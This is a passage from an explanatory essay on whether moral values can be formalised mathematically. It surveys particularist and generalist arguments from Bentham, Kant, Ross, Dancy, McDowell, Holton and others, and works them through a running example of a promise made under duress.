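# Can moral values be formalised mathematically? Context-dependence, formal models and the evidence from moral choices

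## What it would mean to write moral values as mathematics

Moral philosophers disagree about whether right and wrong follow general rules and, if they do, how exactly those rules could be stated. Some hold that what is right depends on context in ways no formula could capture, while others reply that a formula can describe dependence on context as well as it can describe anything else. A formal model of morality would be a mathematical rule that takes a description of a situation and returns a moral verdict (this act is permissible, that one wrong) or a ranking of the available acts. Context means everything about the situation other than the feature being weighed, including who acts, what else is true and which options are open.

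Suppose Anna has promised to pay Ben £500 on Friday. If she promised freely, in return for work he did on her roof, she ought to pay. If Ben held a knife to her until she promised, and he is now in prison and can't harm her, it seems clear that she may keep her money.

A formal model of the case would take as input the two options, paying and not paying, and a list of facts: that Anna promised, how Ben got her to promise, what the money means to each of them, and whether anyone else needs it more. It would return a verdict on each option. If Anna promised freely, paying is permissible and not paying is wrong. If she promised at knifepoint, both are permissible. These two rules are already a formal model, but a very poor one, because they don't cover any other situation, such as one in which Ben threatened only to stop speaking to her.

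### Four claims

People who say that a formula can or cannot capture morality may have any of four claims in mind:

1. Some function from situations to verdicts exists.
2. A finite text could state that function.
3. The statement is short and general enough to be informative.
4. A person or a machine could apply it to an actual case.

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts the first claim, because it assumes very little. In mathematics, a function is any pairing that gives each input exactly one output, and the pairing need not follow a pattern. Selim Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007) gives the example of a function that adds two whole numbers if both are even and multiplies them otherwise, so that 2 and 4 give 6 while 3 and 4 give 12. This is a single function, although its description has two parts and the context determines which part applies. A morality that works differently in different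 contexts can likewise be a single function, as long as the facts of a situation determine the verdict.

Philosophers call that proviso supervenience, which means that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. If Anna ought to pay, then anyone whose circumstances match hers in every detail ought to pay too. Pekka Väyrynen (2018) points out in *Reasons and Moral Principles* that even philosophers hostile to moral principles can accept a function that pairs complete descriptions of worlds with verdicts.

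The second, stronger claim is that morality is codifiable, meaning that a finite set of finite, exceptionless principles can state it. A function can exist without being codifiable. The digits of π never end or repeat, yet a short formula generates all of them. An endless string of digits chosen by throwing dice almost certainly has no such formula, so the only way to specify it is to list every digit. Particularists, the philosophers most sceptical of principles, suspect that the moral verdicts on all possible situations are more like the random digits than the digits of π.

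A finite statement can still be worthless. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, then "murder is wrong" has no exceptions but doesn't help anyone decide which killings are murders. A statement can also include too much. A complete description of Anna's world would include the weather on Mars, and Väyrynen notes that irrelevant information can destroy an explanation. Exceptions lengthen a statement more gradually. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a rule against killing, which needs an exception for self-defence, which in turn needs an exception for people who overreact to an attack. Nobody has settled how many such exceptions a rule can have before it stops being a principle. Generality comes in degrees, so two people could agree on every clause of a forty-clause rule about promises and still disagree over whether it was a principle.

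The fourth claim concerns use. Philosophers distinguish standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares this to the stock market: "buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in but is little help to someone choosing shares today, who would do better with "have a diversified portfolio". So a rule may be short and true but still unusable. A computer could also use a rule with ten million clauses, too many for any reader to survey. Even a plain rule takes some judgement to apply. Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: does a Jeep standing in a park as a war memorial break the rule "no vehicles in the park"? Similarly, a model of Anna's case would need someone, or something, to decide whether what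 Ben did counts as a threat.

### What people judge and what is right

Each of the four claims has two versions, because a formal model might describe either what people judge to be right or what is right. A model of people's judgements succeeds if it predicts that those who hear Anna's story will excuse her from paying, whether or not they are correct to do so. If everybody in a town thought that a promise binds no matter how the other party got it, a one-line model would predict their verdicts perfectly. But its success would give a woman in Anna's position no reason to conclude that she must pay.

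Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), distinguished laws of nature, by which everything does happen, from moral laws, by which everything ought to happen but often does not. He left the empirical study of human conduct to what he called practical anthropology and refused to rest any moral law on it. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), instead treated the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. Some of these convictions mislead, and a theorist must discard those that conflict with others that stand up better to reflection. But Ross thought ethics had no equivalent of the observations a physicist can use to check common opinion. A good model of considered moral judgements would therefore be evidence about morality on Ross's view but would belong to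 anthropology on Kant's, even though Kant too believed that ordinary people's reasoning agreed with his principle.

Behavioural scientists have added a newer kind of evidence by fitting short equations to the choices people make when they can give money away or profit from harming others. This evidence bears directly on whether people's choices follow a simple rule. Drawing conclusions from it about morality itself requires a further argument, of the kind that Ross accepted and Kant did not.

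### From one principle to many, and to none

Doubts about exactness in ethics are much older than the equations. In *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, the first book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle told his audience to expect only as much precision as a subject allows. Just actions vary so much, and people disagree about them so much, that justice can seem like mere convention. Good things can also do harm, since wealth has ruined some people and courage has destroyed others. He thought we should accept ethical truths that hold for the most part. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant that there are no exact moral principles at all.

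Jeremy Bentham wanted the precision. His *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) contains something close to a formal model. Take each person whose interests an act affects, and estimate the value of every pleasure and pain the act brings that person, by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Include the later pleasures and pains that follow from the first ones. Subtract the pains from the pleasures, and then combine the results for everybody. In modern notation, the tendency of an act *a* is

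T(*a*) = Σᵢ [Pᵢ(*a*) − Nᵢ(*a*)]

where Pᵢ(*a*) and Nᵢ(*a*) are the total values of the pleasures and the pains that *a* brings to person *i*. If T(*a*) is positive, the act has a good tendency on the whole. In this formula Ben's knife matters only through its effects on pleasure and pain: Anna's loss, Ben's gain, and whatever encouragement her payment would give to other people with knives. Bentham did not expect anyone to run the calculation before every moral judgement. He thought one should keep it in view, and that a judgement became more exact the nearer it came to the full procedure.

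Kant also looked for a single principle, but his applies to a maxim, the rule on which a person acts. In one of his examples, someone in distress considers making a promise that he does not intend to keep. He could not will that everyone in difficulty should do the same, since nobody would then believe such promises and the maxim would destroy itself. A maxim passes or fails this test without any summing. Kant thought that even a person with no experience of the world could use the test. He also warned that the ease of applying a principle is no sure proof that it is sound, and he granted that knowing where a moral law applies takes judgement sharpened by experience.

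Ross found theories of both kinds too simple. He proposed seven types of duty:

- fidelity, the duty to keep promises, including implicit ones;
- reparation, for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude, for services one has received;
- justice, which for Ross meant distributing happiness according to merit;
- beneficence, the duty to improve the condition of others;
- self-improvement, in virtue or intelligence;
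- non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others, which he thought more binding than the duty to help them.

Ross did not claim that the list was complete or final. He called its members prima facie duties and apologised for the phrase, which suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. Philosophers now more often speak of pro tanto reasons, which count for or against an act and still count when other reasons outweigh them. If Anna made her promise freely but spends the £500 on getting an injured stranger to hospital, Ross would say that she did right but still owes Ben some amends.

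To show that a promise has weight of its own, Ross supposed that keeping it would do 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would do 1,001 units for another, with all other consequences equal in value. Someone who aimed only to do the most good would break it. Ross thought that only a much greater difference could justify breaking the promise. He did not say how much greater, because as far as he could see there are no general rules for comparing the strength of duties, and he quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

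Ross also argued that rightness differs from mathematical properties because it depends on an act's whole nature. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, and none of its other properties pulls the opposite way. An act that keeps a promise may also injure someone, so keeping the promise does not settle whether the act is right. This is a weak objection to formal models, because a function can take opposed features as inputs. Physicists use a formula for Ross's own comparison, a body moving under several forces at once. The obstacle to formalising his theory is that it has no rule for how strongly each feature counts.

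Ross was therefore a generalist about single duties and close to a particularist about overall verdicts. Generalism is the view that morality is best understood through general principles, and particularism is a family of views that deny principles this fundamental role. Modern particularists such as Jonathan Dancy and Margaret Little reject even a fixed list of duties, because they think a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it, or not at all, in another. John McDowell is an ally, though he tends not to use the label. Dancy writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that the strongest defensible version admits there may be some moral principles but denies that moral thought depends on a supply of them. On this view, principles are at best aids that a morally sensitive person would not need.

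This view is stronger than the familiar complaint that moral decisions are not mechanical. Chappell (2005) insists on the difference in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*. Kant and Ross could have agreed with the complaint, since both left room for judgement. Particularists can point out that centuries of searching have produced no widely accepted principle, although a true one might just be hard to find. Generalists reply that a principle can include its own exceptions. For example, a promise gives a reason to act unless it resulted from deception or duress.

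### Facts, reasons and verdicts

Much of this argument uses a picture of morality that Berker divides into three levels. The lowest level consists of non-moral facts, such as that Anna promised and that Ben held a knife. Those facts give rise to reasons, which form the middle level. Each reason has a weight and a valence, which is positive if the reason counts for the act and negative if it counts against. Together, the reasons determine the verdicts, which form the top level. A formal model of this kind needs one rule to get from facts to reasons and another, which Berker calls the combinatorial function, to get from reasons to verdicts.

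The division matters because context can enter at more than one place. Perhaps the knife prevents the promise from giving Anna any reason to pay. Or perhaps the promise does give her a reason, and a stronger reason against rewarding threats outweighs it. The verdict is the same either way, but the models differ, and they may disagree about the next case. Berker's account of where the main positions put context comes to this:

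| Position | Which facts give reasons, and of which valence | What fixes the weight of a reason | How reasons yield a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Pleasure always counts for an act, pain always against | The amount of pleasure or pain | Addition; the act with the highest total is right |
| Ross | Seven kinds of fact, each with a constant valence | The circumstances, by no general rule | Apparently addition |
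| Particularism | It varies with context | It varies with context | By no finite formula |

The table has no row for Kant because Berker doubts that anyone could translate Kantian theories into talk of weighed reasons without badly damaging them. Many philosophers accept the three levels, but the levels build in some assumptions about how morality works. A formal model could leave out the middle level and map facts directly to verdicts.

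## Whether right and wrong follow any finite rule

The crudest way to map facts directly to verdicts is a table. Each row would pair a complete description of a possible act, including the world around it, with a verdict. Supervenience guarantees that such a table exists if acts have moral verdicts at all.

To see why, take Anna's refusal to pay the £500 that Ben extorted from her at knifepoint, and let D₁ be a complete non-moral description of it. Her refusal is permissible. Any other act that fits D₁ must be permissible too, because there is no moral difference without some non-moral difference. So it is true, in this world and in any other, that an act is permissible if it fits D₁. The same reasoning works for every other possible act, so the table is a function. Finally, one can collect all the descriptions whose verdict is "permissible" and join them together:

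An act is permissible if and only if it fits D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

This statement has no exceptions and contains no moral words after the "if", but generalists and particularists agree that it isn't a moral principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their reasons: it is a gigantic disjunction, it is full of irrelevant information and it explains nothing. Two stories that differ only in the colour of Ben's tie need separate rows, and nothing in the table marks the knife as relevant and the tie as irrelevant. Väyrynen observes that a genuine principle must also support claims about what would have been right if the facts had been different. The table does support them, since one can look up another row, and it fails only as an explanation. No one could have filled it in without already knowing the verdicts.

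The dispute is therefore about whether the table can be compressed into a finite statement. There are infinitely many possible situations, if only because an act could affect any number of people. All finite texts can be put in a single list, shortest first, but no list could contain every way of filling in the verdict column. Given any list of columns, reversing the first verdict of the first column, the second verdict of the second, and so on produces a column that isn't on the list. So there are far more possible columns than texts, and almost all columns have no finite statement. Morality could be an exception, so an argument that it compresses, or that it doesn't, has to draw on more than supervenience.

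### Going on in the same way

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that a good person's understanding of how to live cannot be reduced to a set of rules. His example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right to something, even though giving it to them will upset somebody else. Someone who can't tell when this is so isn't reliably kind, because she will sometimes do the wrong thing. McDowell concluded that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others, and that virtue is a single, complex sensitivity to what situations require.

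He thought it quite implausible that anyone could write this sensitivity down. However carefully a person drew up her code, she would eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

But if she has no rule, what makes her judgements consistent? To be rational she has to treat like cases alike, and it is natural to think that only a rule could make two cases alike. McDowell called this a prejudice. He attacked it with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2 each time. He does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and can't be brought to see that he has made a mistake. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both of these functions, where *n* is the position in the series:

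f(*n*) = 2*n* for every *n*

g(*n*) = 2*n* up to *n* = 500, and 4*n* − 1000 after that

His behaviour so far also fits endlessly many other rules. His saying "I'm adding 2 each time" doesn't settle which one he is following, because he has used those words in only a finite number of cases, and they leave the same room for divergence. McDowell thought that supposing that understanding the instruction is like having clockwork in the mind that produces the right numbers gives nobody further grounds for expecting 1002, because the evidence for the clockwork is the same finite stretch of behaviour.

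McDowell had no wish to undermine our confidence that people won't suddenly write 1004. He asked what that confidence rests on. Following the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, he traced it to people's shared interests and feelings, and to their shared sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and which things are alike. This can seem alarmingly little, a reaction McDowell described as vertigo. He thought that people comfort themselves by imagining that rules are like rails, which hold us on course whatever we are like.

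McDowell accepted that arithmetic has rules people can state, but he argued that even a stated rule guides only those who already share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If that dependence doesn't make arithmetic arbitrary, it doesn't make ethics arbitrary either. Two people may disagree about whether a remark was cruel until one runs out of arguments and can only say "Don't you see?" She may still be right about something the other has missed.

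Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following without Reasons*, warns that the usual label for Wittgenstein's discussion runs together several distinct issues. Two of them matter for a formal model of morality. One is what makes it true that a person is following rule f rather than rule g, and the other is whether a practice has a finite rule at all. The number series raises the first problem as sharply as any example could, yet "add 2" is plainly a finite rule. So if doubts about rule-following ruled out moral principles, they would rule out arithmetic as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they would extend to every use of concepts and to logic itself. A Kantian could accept that the moral law is in the same position as modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q".

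McDowell's argument undermines one reason for believing in a moral code, that nobody could judge consistently without one, but it gives no reason to think that there isn't a code. For that, he relied on how implausible codification looks to someone who no longer assumes that consistent judgement requires a code. People who have tried to write down what they believe about promises may well find it implausible too, but they would have had the same trouble if the correct code existed and was very long.

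### Acts that share no description

In a later essay, quoted in Tsu (2012), *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, McDowell made the related suggestion that, however many examples we list of things to which a moral term applies, there may be no way to group just those things together in non-moral language. For example, someone can be cruel by pulling the legs off a spider, hiding a letter from a lonely man, or praising one child warmly in front of another. A full description of these acts in non-moral terms might include nothing that they share and that harmless acts lack. Philosophers who accept the suggestion say that cruelty is "shapeless" at the non-moral level. The same could be true of kindness, which can involve telling someone a painful truth or tactfully staying silent.

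This claim has a weak and a strong version. On the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include any non-moral pattern, so a person can master the word without knowing of one. On the strong version, cruel acts have no such pattern in common. The weak version is plausible but doesn't rule out much. People called robins and penguins birds long before anybody knew that all birds descend from a common ancestor, and someone who knew which acts were cruel might likewise discover what unites them. The strong version would rule out such a discovery, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone could establish it just by thinking about moral words and concepts. Tsu points out that McDowell himself says only that there need not be a pattern.

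Even the strong version of shapelessness might not rule out a formal model. Tsu's example of a word without a unifying shape is "jade", which applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. He dismisses "either jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as something they have in common. Even if it is trivial, it is a complete rule for using the word. If "cruelty" covered forty different kinds of act, as "jade" covers two minerals, a formal model could list all forty, and shapelessness would rule out codification only if the list never ended.

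### What a learner picks up

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), begins with an example of how new information changes a moral judgement. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she was right. Then we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and return to our first opinion. At each step, our judgement depends on facts that we could state without moral words.

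Their main argument is about how people learn the word "right". A child hears it applied to a limited number of cases and then applies it to new ones. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, a finite creature could not do this unless right acts had something in common that it could recognise. If they do, a pattern can replace the endless list of complete descriptions, and that pattern is a moral principle.

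The pattern can be complicated. Wittgenstein thought that games have no feature in common and only resemble each other in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Suppose that chess and draughts share one feature, draughts and tennis share another, and tennis and football share a third. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would reply that all four games have at least one of these three features, and that this is a pattern someone can learn.

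They also argue that moral words apply to acts because of what those acts are like. If someone objects to contraception because it is unnatural, we ask why he doesn't object to spectacles. If right acts shared no non-moral pattern, it would be incredible that people applied the word to them so consistently. Tsu replies that this argument needs a standard of similarity. Jadeite and nephrite, for example, are alike by some standards and unlike by others. Until someone specifies which similarities count, a particularist can agree that similar acts deserve similar verdicts but deny that any principle follows.

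Dancy answers the argument about learning with a theory from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. On this theory, people learn "bird" by picking up what is typical of birds, such as wings, feathers and flight. As the theory predicts, they take longer to recognise a penguin than a robin, but they still count the penguin as a bird because it has enough of the typical features. Dancy thinks that people could learn "right" in the same way, even if no feature is common to all right acts.

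This reply succeeds against the demand for a single common feature, but it doesn't rule out finite rules, because "enough of the typical features" is itself a rule. If there are four typical features and a bird needs any three of them, the rule has four clauses, one for each set of three. A particularist would have to add that right acts have infinitely many typical features, or that nothing fixes how many are enough, and neither claim follows from the psychology.

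Tsu reports a harder objection from Jay Garfield, that a pattern children can learn should be fairly short and clear, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people often know more than they can state, as with the grammar of their first language, and that a trained neural network can classify new cases without anyone having stated a principle. But they would then have to explain how a child learns something so complicated from so few examples.

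Perhaps the child doesn't look for a non-moral pattern at all. Tsu imagines a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. A Chinese observer sees an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common and still not know why they were pious or what else would be. She has found a pattern in the movements, but she needs to understand the point of the concept. McDowell described moral teaching in a similar way. A pupil sees a few examples, with some talk about why each was the thing to do, and then copes with new cases. If he had to work out a hidden formula from so little, his success would be even more surprising. McDowell preferred to say that such teaching, given a common human nature, changes which similarities the pupil notices.

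Perhaps only people who already have some moral concepts can see the pattern in cruel acts. That is a good explanation of how people learn, but it doesn't show that the pattern has no finite description. If cruel acts are united by how they strike people with a certain upbringing, then a description of the acts together with a description of those people would capture the pattern. Human beings are finite, so the description of the people is presumably finite too, even if it is as long as a full account of a brain.

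Nobody would call an account of a brain a moral principle. Such an account also describes only what competent speakers would judge to be cruel, and they might be mistaken, or have no opinion about a case very unlike those they grew up with. The argument from learning therefore makes it likely that their judgements follow some finite pattern, possibly an extremely complicated one, but it gives much less reason to think that cruelty itself does.

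### What a wise person must know

In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue for moral principles from the existence of moral knowledge, which most particularists accept. They argue that if people know what is right, and this knowledge requires principles, then principles govern what is right as well as what people say about it. They reject Jackson, Pettit and Smith's attempt to derive principles from competence with moral concepts.

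McKeever and Ridge argue in two stages. First, they think people could not make justified moral judgements from limited descriptions of a situation, as they do, without hedged principles, which hold if nothing interferes. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of their book gives the example that if an act would be pleasant, that is a reason to do it, as long as no other feature of the situation explains why it isn't a reason. Second, they argue that the hedge can be removed. A practically wise person can work out what is right even in unfamiliar circumstances, once she has the non-moral facts. She would never finish checking if there were no limit to the features that could give a reason or cancel one, so there must be a manageable number of them. The hedged principles become exceptionless when "no other feature" is replaced with "none of these features" and a complete list.

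Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, discusses McKeever and Ridge's example of Wanda, a wise woman who visits an entirely alien culture. According to McKeever and Ridge, she should be able to judge its practices as soon as she knows all the relevant non-moral facts, and the best explanation is that she already knows every kind of consideration that could matter. They claim that her principles together codify all of morality, though not that she applies them mechanically.

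Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, doubts both stages. Against the first, he points out that people often reach general conclusions from limited evidence. Someone who has seen a hundred swans, all white, may be justified in concluding that all swans are white, and it is far from clear that her justification depends on a true hedged principle linking the hundred to the rest. McKeever and Ridge would have to explain why moral judgement is different. Against the second, he argues that one can believe in moral knowledge without believing that anybody could judge correctly in any completely new situation, though he concedes that our ability to judge what fictional characters do gives some support to the idea that people could.

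His remaining objection is the most damaging because it relies on McKeever and Ridge's own view that anything can be evidence for anything, and that almost anything can undermine that evidence. A detective can't list every possible clue and everything that might discredit one. A muddy boot may be evidence against the gardener until the detective learns that the butler borrowed his boots. Yet detectives sometimes know who committed the crime. If knowledge in general doesn't require a manageable list of considerations, McKeever and Ridge need some special reason why moral knowledge does.

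Leibowitz adds that people can tell an act is dangerous without knowing in advance everything that could make one dangerous. He compares moral wisdom to the skill of an off-road motorcyclist, who copes well with ground slightly different from what she trained on but needs practice when it is very different. He then invents Wendy, who judges as well as Wanda at home and in similar places but can't form any moral judgement in a radically alien one. It would be odd to deny that Wendy is wise. Wanda's abilities become less believable if a supercomputer gives her the location and properties of every particle in the alien world. That amounts to a complete description from the left-hand column of the table, and it isn't obvious that she could supply the verdict.

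Generalists can point out that skill is compatible with rules, since a motorcycle obeys the laws of mechanics whether or not its rider can state them. But this shows only that there could be moral laws behind Wanda's skill, and McKeever and Ridge need to show that there must be. Their argument is strongest for cases fairly like those wise people have already met, because wise people are reliable there. A code covering every possible case would require someone who is reliable in every possible case, and there is little evidence that anyone is.

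### A principle for every case

Richard Holton's view, which he calls principled particularism, gives something to each side. He thinks that a moral principle explains every true moral verdict, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. These claims may sound inconsistent, but they differ only in the order of two phrases:

- For every case, there is a finite set of principles that yields the verdict.
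- There is a finite set of principles that yields the verdict in every case.

The first doesn't imply the second. Similarly, every whole number is smaller than some other whole number, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

Holton protects the principles against exceptions by adding the clause "that's it". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the principle about lying becomes that if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. The clause means that, given the facts, no other principle supersedes this one. In Anna's case, one principle would be that if she promised to pay, and that's it, she must pay. Because Ben had a knife, the clause doesn't hold, and a principle about promises made under threat applies instead. Yet another principle might supersede that one if Ben needed exactly £500 for his daughter's operation and Anna could easily spare it. Each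 principle is finite, and the clause makes it exceptionless, but Holton claims that there are always further principles.

In a parallel case from law, H. L. A. Hart held that nobody can state all the exceptions to a legal rule, but that the rule can still bind people. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* develops a logical framework for this position. Hart's position fits how lawyers talk, since a judge can apply a rule against breach of contract without claiming to know every excuse that a court will ever accept.

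Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, objects that the "that's it" premise involves a vicious circle. A circle could arise because, to know that nothing supersedes the principle about promises, Anna has to know which other principles apply to her case, and each of those has its own "that's it" clause. If there were finitely many principles, she could check them all. Holton denies that there are, so she may never be entitled to say "that's it". This makes his principles doubtful as guides, though they could still be true and explain why she may keep her money.

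Holton does not prove that the exceptions are endless, and McKeever and Ridge do not prove that they run out. If Holton is right, a formal model of promising could give the correct verdict in every case its makers had considered, but someone could always describe another case in which it failed. The makers could fix each failure by adding a finite clause, but no finite number of clauses would cover every case.

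## Reasons that weaken, vanish or reverse with context

Holton's exceptions concern overall verdicts, whereas the best-known argument for particularism starts with the individual reasons that go into a verdict. It rests on what Dancy calls holism about reasons, the view that a reason in one context may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another. The opposite view, atomism, is that a fact which is a reason in one context is the same kind of reason in every context. Dancy finds atomism in Ross, whose seven kinds of duty always count in the same direction.

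Suppose someone at dinner thinks of a funny remark. Its humour is normally a reason to make it. If the remark would also insult the host, then on the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its humour may be no reason at all to make it, rather than a reason that the insult outweighs. During a widow's speech at a funeral, the remark's humour is a reason to keep quiet, because it might make people laugh.

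Dancy gives many cases like this. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout by Berker, collects the best known. When Little Joe squashes worms for fun, his pleasure counts against what he is doing. If every right action pains Satan, his pain is no reason to stop acting rightly. Someone who borrows a book from a friend has a reason to return it, but not if the friend stole it from the library. Someone who promises under duress has no reason to keep the promise. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy adds that an act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it as a protest if the law interferes in private life.

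Holism is a claim about what is possible, so a few imaginary cases can support it. Even if promises in fact always count in favour of keeping them, holism can still be true as long as there could be a context in which they didn't. This means that no number of ordinary cases can refute it.

Anna's case suggests that a threat can cancel the reason a promise gives, not just outweigh it. When she promised freely but spent the £500 getting a stranger to hospital, she still owed Ben some amends. But it would be strange to think she owes him any for breaking a promise she made at knifepoint. Or suppose she would hardly miss the money, and nobody would ever hear of the payment, so it couldn't encourage others to make such threats. If the promise still gave her a reason to pay, there would be very little to outweigh it, yet she still seems to have no obligation.

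### Reasons and their conditions

Dancy separates the fact that is a reason from other facts that affect whether it is one, or how strong a reason it is. He has names for these other facts:

- An enabler makes another fact a reason when it would not otherwise be one. That a remark is funny is a reason to make it only if the audience will appreciate it.
- A disabler, or defeater, stops another fact from being a reason, as the insult to the host does.
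- An intensifier strengthens a reason. That a stranger needs help is a stronger reason to help her if nobody else is nearby.
- An attenuator weakens a reason without removing it. A funny remark is less worth making if half the table has heard it before.

In a handout, Berker adds flippers, which reverse the valence of a reason, and points out that conditions can have conditions of their own. For example, an enabler may need an enabler, and an attenuator may weaken an intensifier.

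One can accept this distinction without being a particularist, as McKeever and Ridge (2007) do in *Turning on Default Reasons*. If someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch, her reason to go is that she promised. Her being able to go isn't part of that reason, although she would have no reason to go if she couldn't.

### Putting the conditions into the reason

Atomists can reject Dancy's account of some of his cases. A utilitarian may insist that Little Joe's pleasure does count in favour of squashing the worms, and that the case repels us because it reveals something nasty about Joe. This reply is much less plausible for the stolen book. For cases of that kind, Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have proposed that Dancy mentions only part of the reason. On their view, the complete reason to return a book is that one borrowed it from its rightful owner, and the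 complete reason to keep a promise is that one made it freely. These facts count the same way wherever they hold. Anna's case is no exception, because she did not promise freely.

Dancy objects that atomists who start putting conditions into the reason will have trouble stopping. They would have to include every enabler, the enablers of those enablers and the absence of every disabler, until the reason was nearly as long as a complete description of the situation. Nobody could deliberate with such a reason, and it would hardly ever occur twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the worry that people could not be said to act for reasons of that size. Berker replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any one of Dancy's cases. Dancy can answer that even if the conditions do run out, they need not. But this shows only that reasons need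 not be invariant, which is less than he originally claimed.

The dispute is partly about what to call a reason. If someone heats dry wood and it catches fire, we say the heat caused the fire and don't usually mention the oxygen. The philosopher Garrett Cullity defends a similar treatment of reasons. He argues that even if B would have prevented A, the absence of B need not belong in the explanation of A, because that depends on what people could reasonably expect. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, points out that a generalist could accept this argument too. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, also compares justification with explanation, but thinks the comparison favours atomism, since a complete explanation of the fire would include the oxygen.

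The choice makes no difference to the output of a formal model. Let *p* be 1 if Anna promised and 0 if she didn't, let *t* be 1 if Ben threatened her and 0 if he didn't, and let *w* be the weight of a free promise. The promise then contributes

*c* = *w* × *p* × (1 − *t*)

to the case for paying. If she promised freely, *c* = *w*, and if she promised at knifepoint, *c* = 0. A holist will say that *p* stands for the reason and *t* for a disabler. An atomist will say that the product *p* × (1 − *t*) stands for the reason, a free promise. They get the same number in every case. Both also need an interaction, since the effect of promising depends on whether there was a threat.

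More recently, Dancy has relied less on moral cases than on a comparison with other kinds of reasons. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. A metaphor that improves one poem can make another trite. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should have a different logic from all these others, especially as nobody can say exactly which reasons are the moral ones.

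Berker doubts that holism about belief is as uncontroversial as Dancy thinks. Many philosophers of knowledge would say that how things look is only part of the basic reason for believing anything about their colour. The drug may also be an unusual case, since it is much less clear what could reverse someone's reasons for believing that 1 + 2 = 3.

Crisp objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. Having borrowed a book matters because of something else, perhaps respect for what people own, which might always count in the same direction. Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, uses lying in a bluffing game to illustrate Dancy's view that a reason against an act can become a reason for it. McKeever and Ridge answer similarly that the reason to bluff at poker is that it raises one's expected winnings, not that it is deceptive. In their view, the game removes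 the reason against deception but doesn't reverse it.

Crisp's own candidate for an invariant reason is that an act would cause suffering to a non-rational being. Suffering can seem to count in favour of an act when it is a deserved punishment or part of an athletic achievement, but a dog can't deserve punishment or pursue athletic achievement. When a vet is right to give a dog a painful injection, the pain still counts against the injection, but the benefit outweighs it. It is hard to think of a case in which a dog's suffering would not count against an act at all.

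If Crisp is right, what he calls strong holism, which rules out invariant reasons, is false. Weak holism, which allows them, could still be true. Dancy can accept this, since his version of particularism leaves room for some invariant reasons. He thinks these would be invariant because of what they are about, not because they are reasons. The dog's suffering also gives a formal model only one input of fixed valence, which is very far from codifying morality.

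### Rules for variable reasons

A set of rules might still capture reasons that vary this much, because the variation may itself follow a rule. Suppose that the pleasure an act would bring is a reason to do it unless the pleasure is malicious, in which case it is no reason. Pleasure is then a variable reason, as holists say, yet one sentence describes all the variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McKeever and Ridge think Kant, who is not regarded as a particularist, held a view of this form. On this view, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

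Dancy replies that even if holism is consistent with principles, it would make them "cosmic accidents". Every coin in Anna's purse may be silver, but only because of how her shopping turned out, and it would be odd to devote a branch of philosophy to finding such regularities. If each reason depends on its context, it might be a similar fluke if all these dependences fit a finite list.

Generalists answer that whether a principle is an accident depends on why it is true, and that holism leaves this open. Suppose that being good just is being a non-malicious pleasure, as being water is being H₂O. Then it is no accident that malicious pleasures aren't good, even though the value of pleasure varies with context. Generalists haven't shown that goodness is anything like this, but they don't need to in order to block an argument from holism. Dancy needs the further premise that the conditions on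 reasons follow no finite pattern, and anyone who accepted that premise would already be close to accepting particularism.

### A rule that removes another rule

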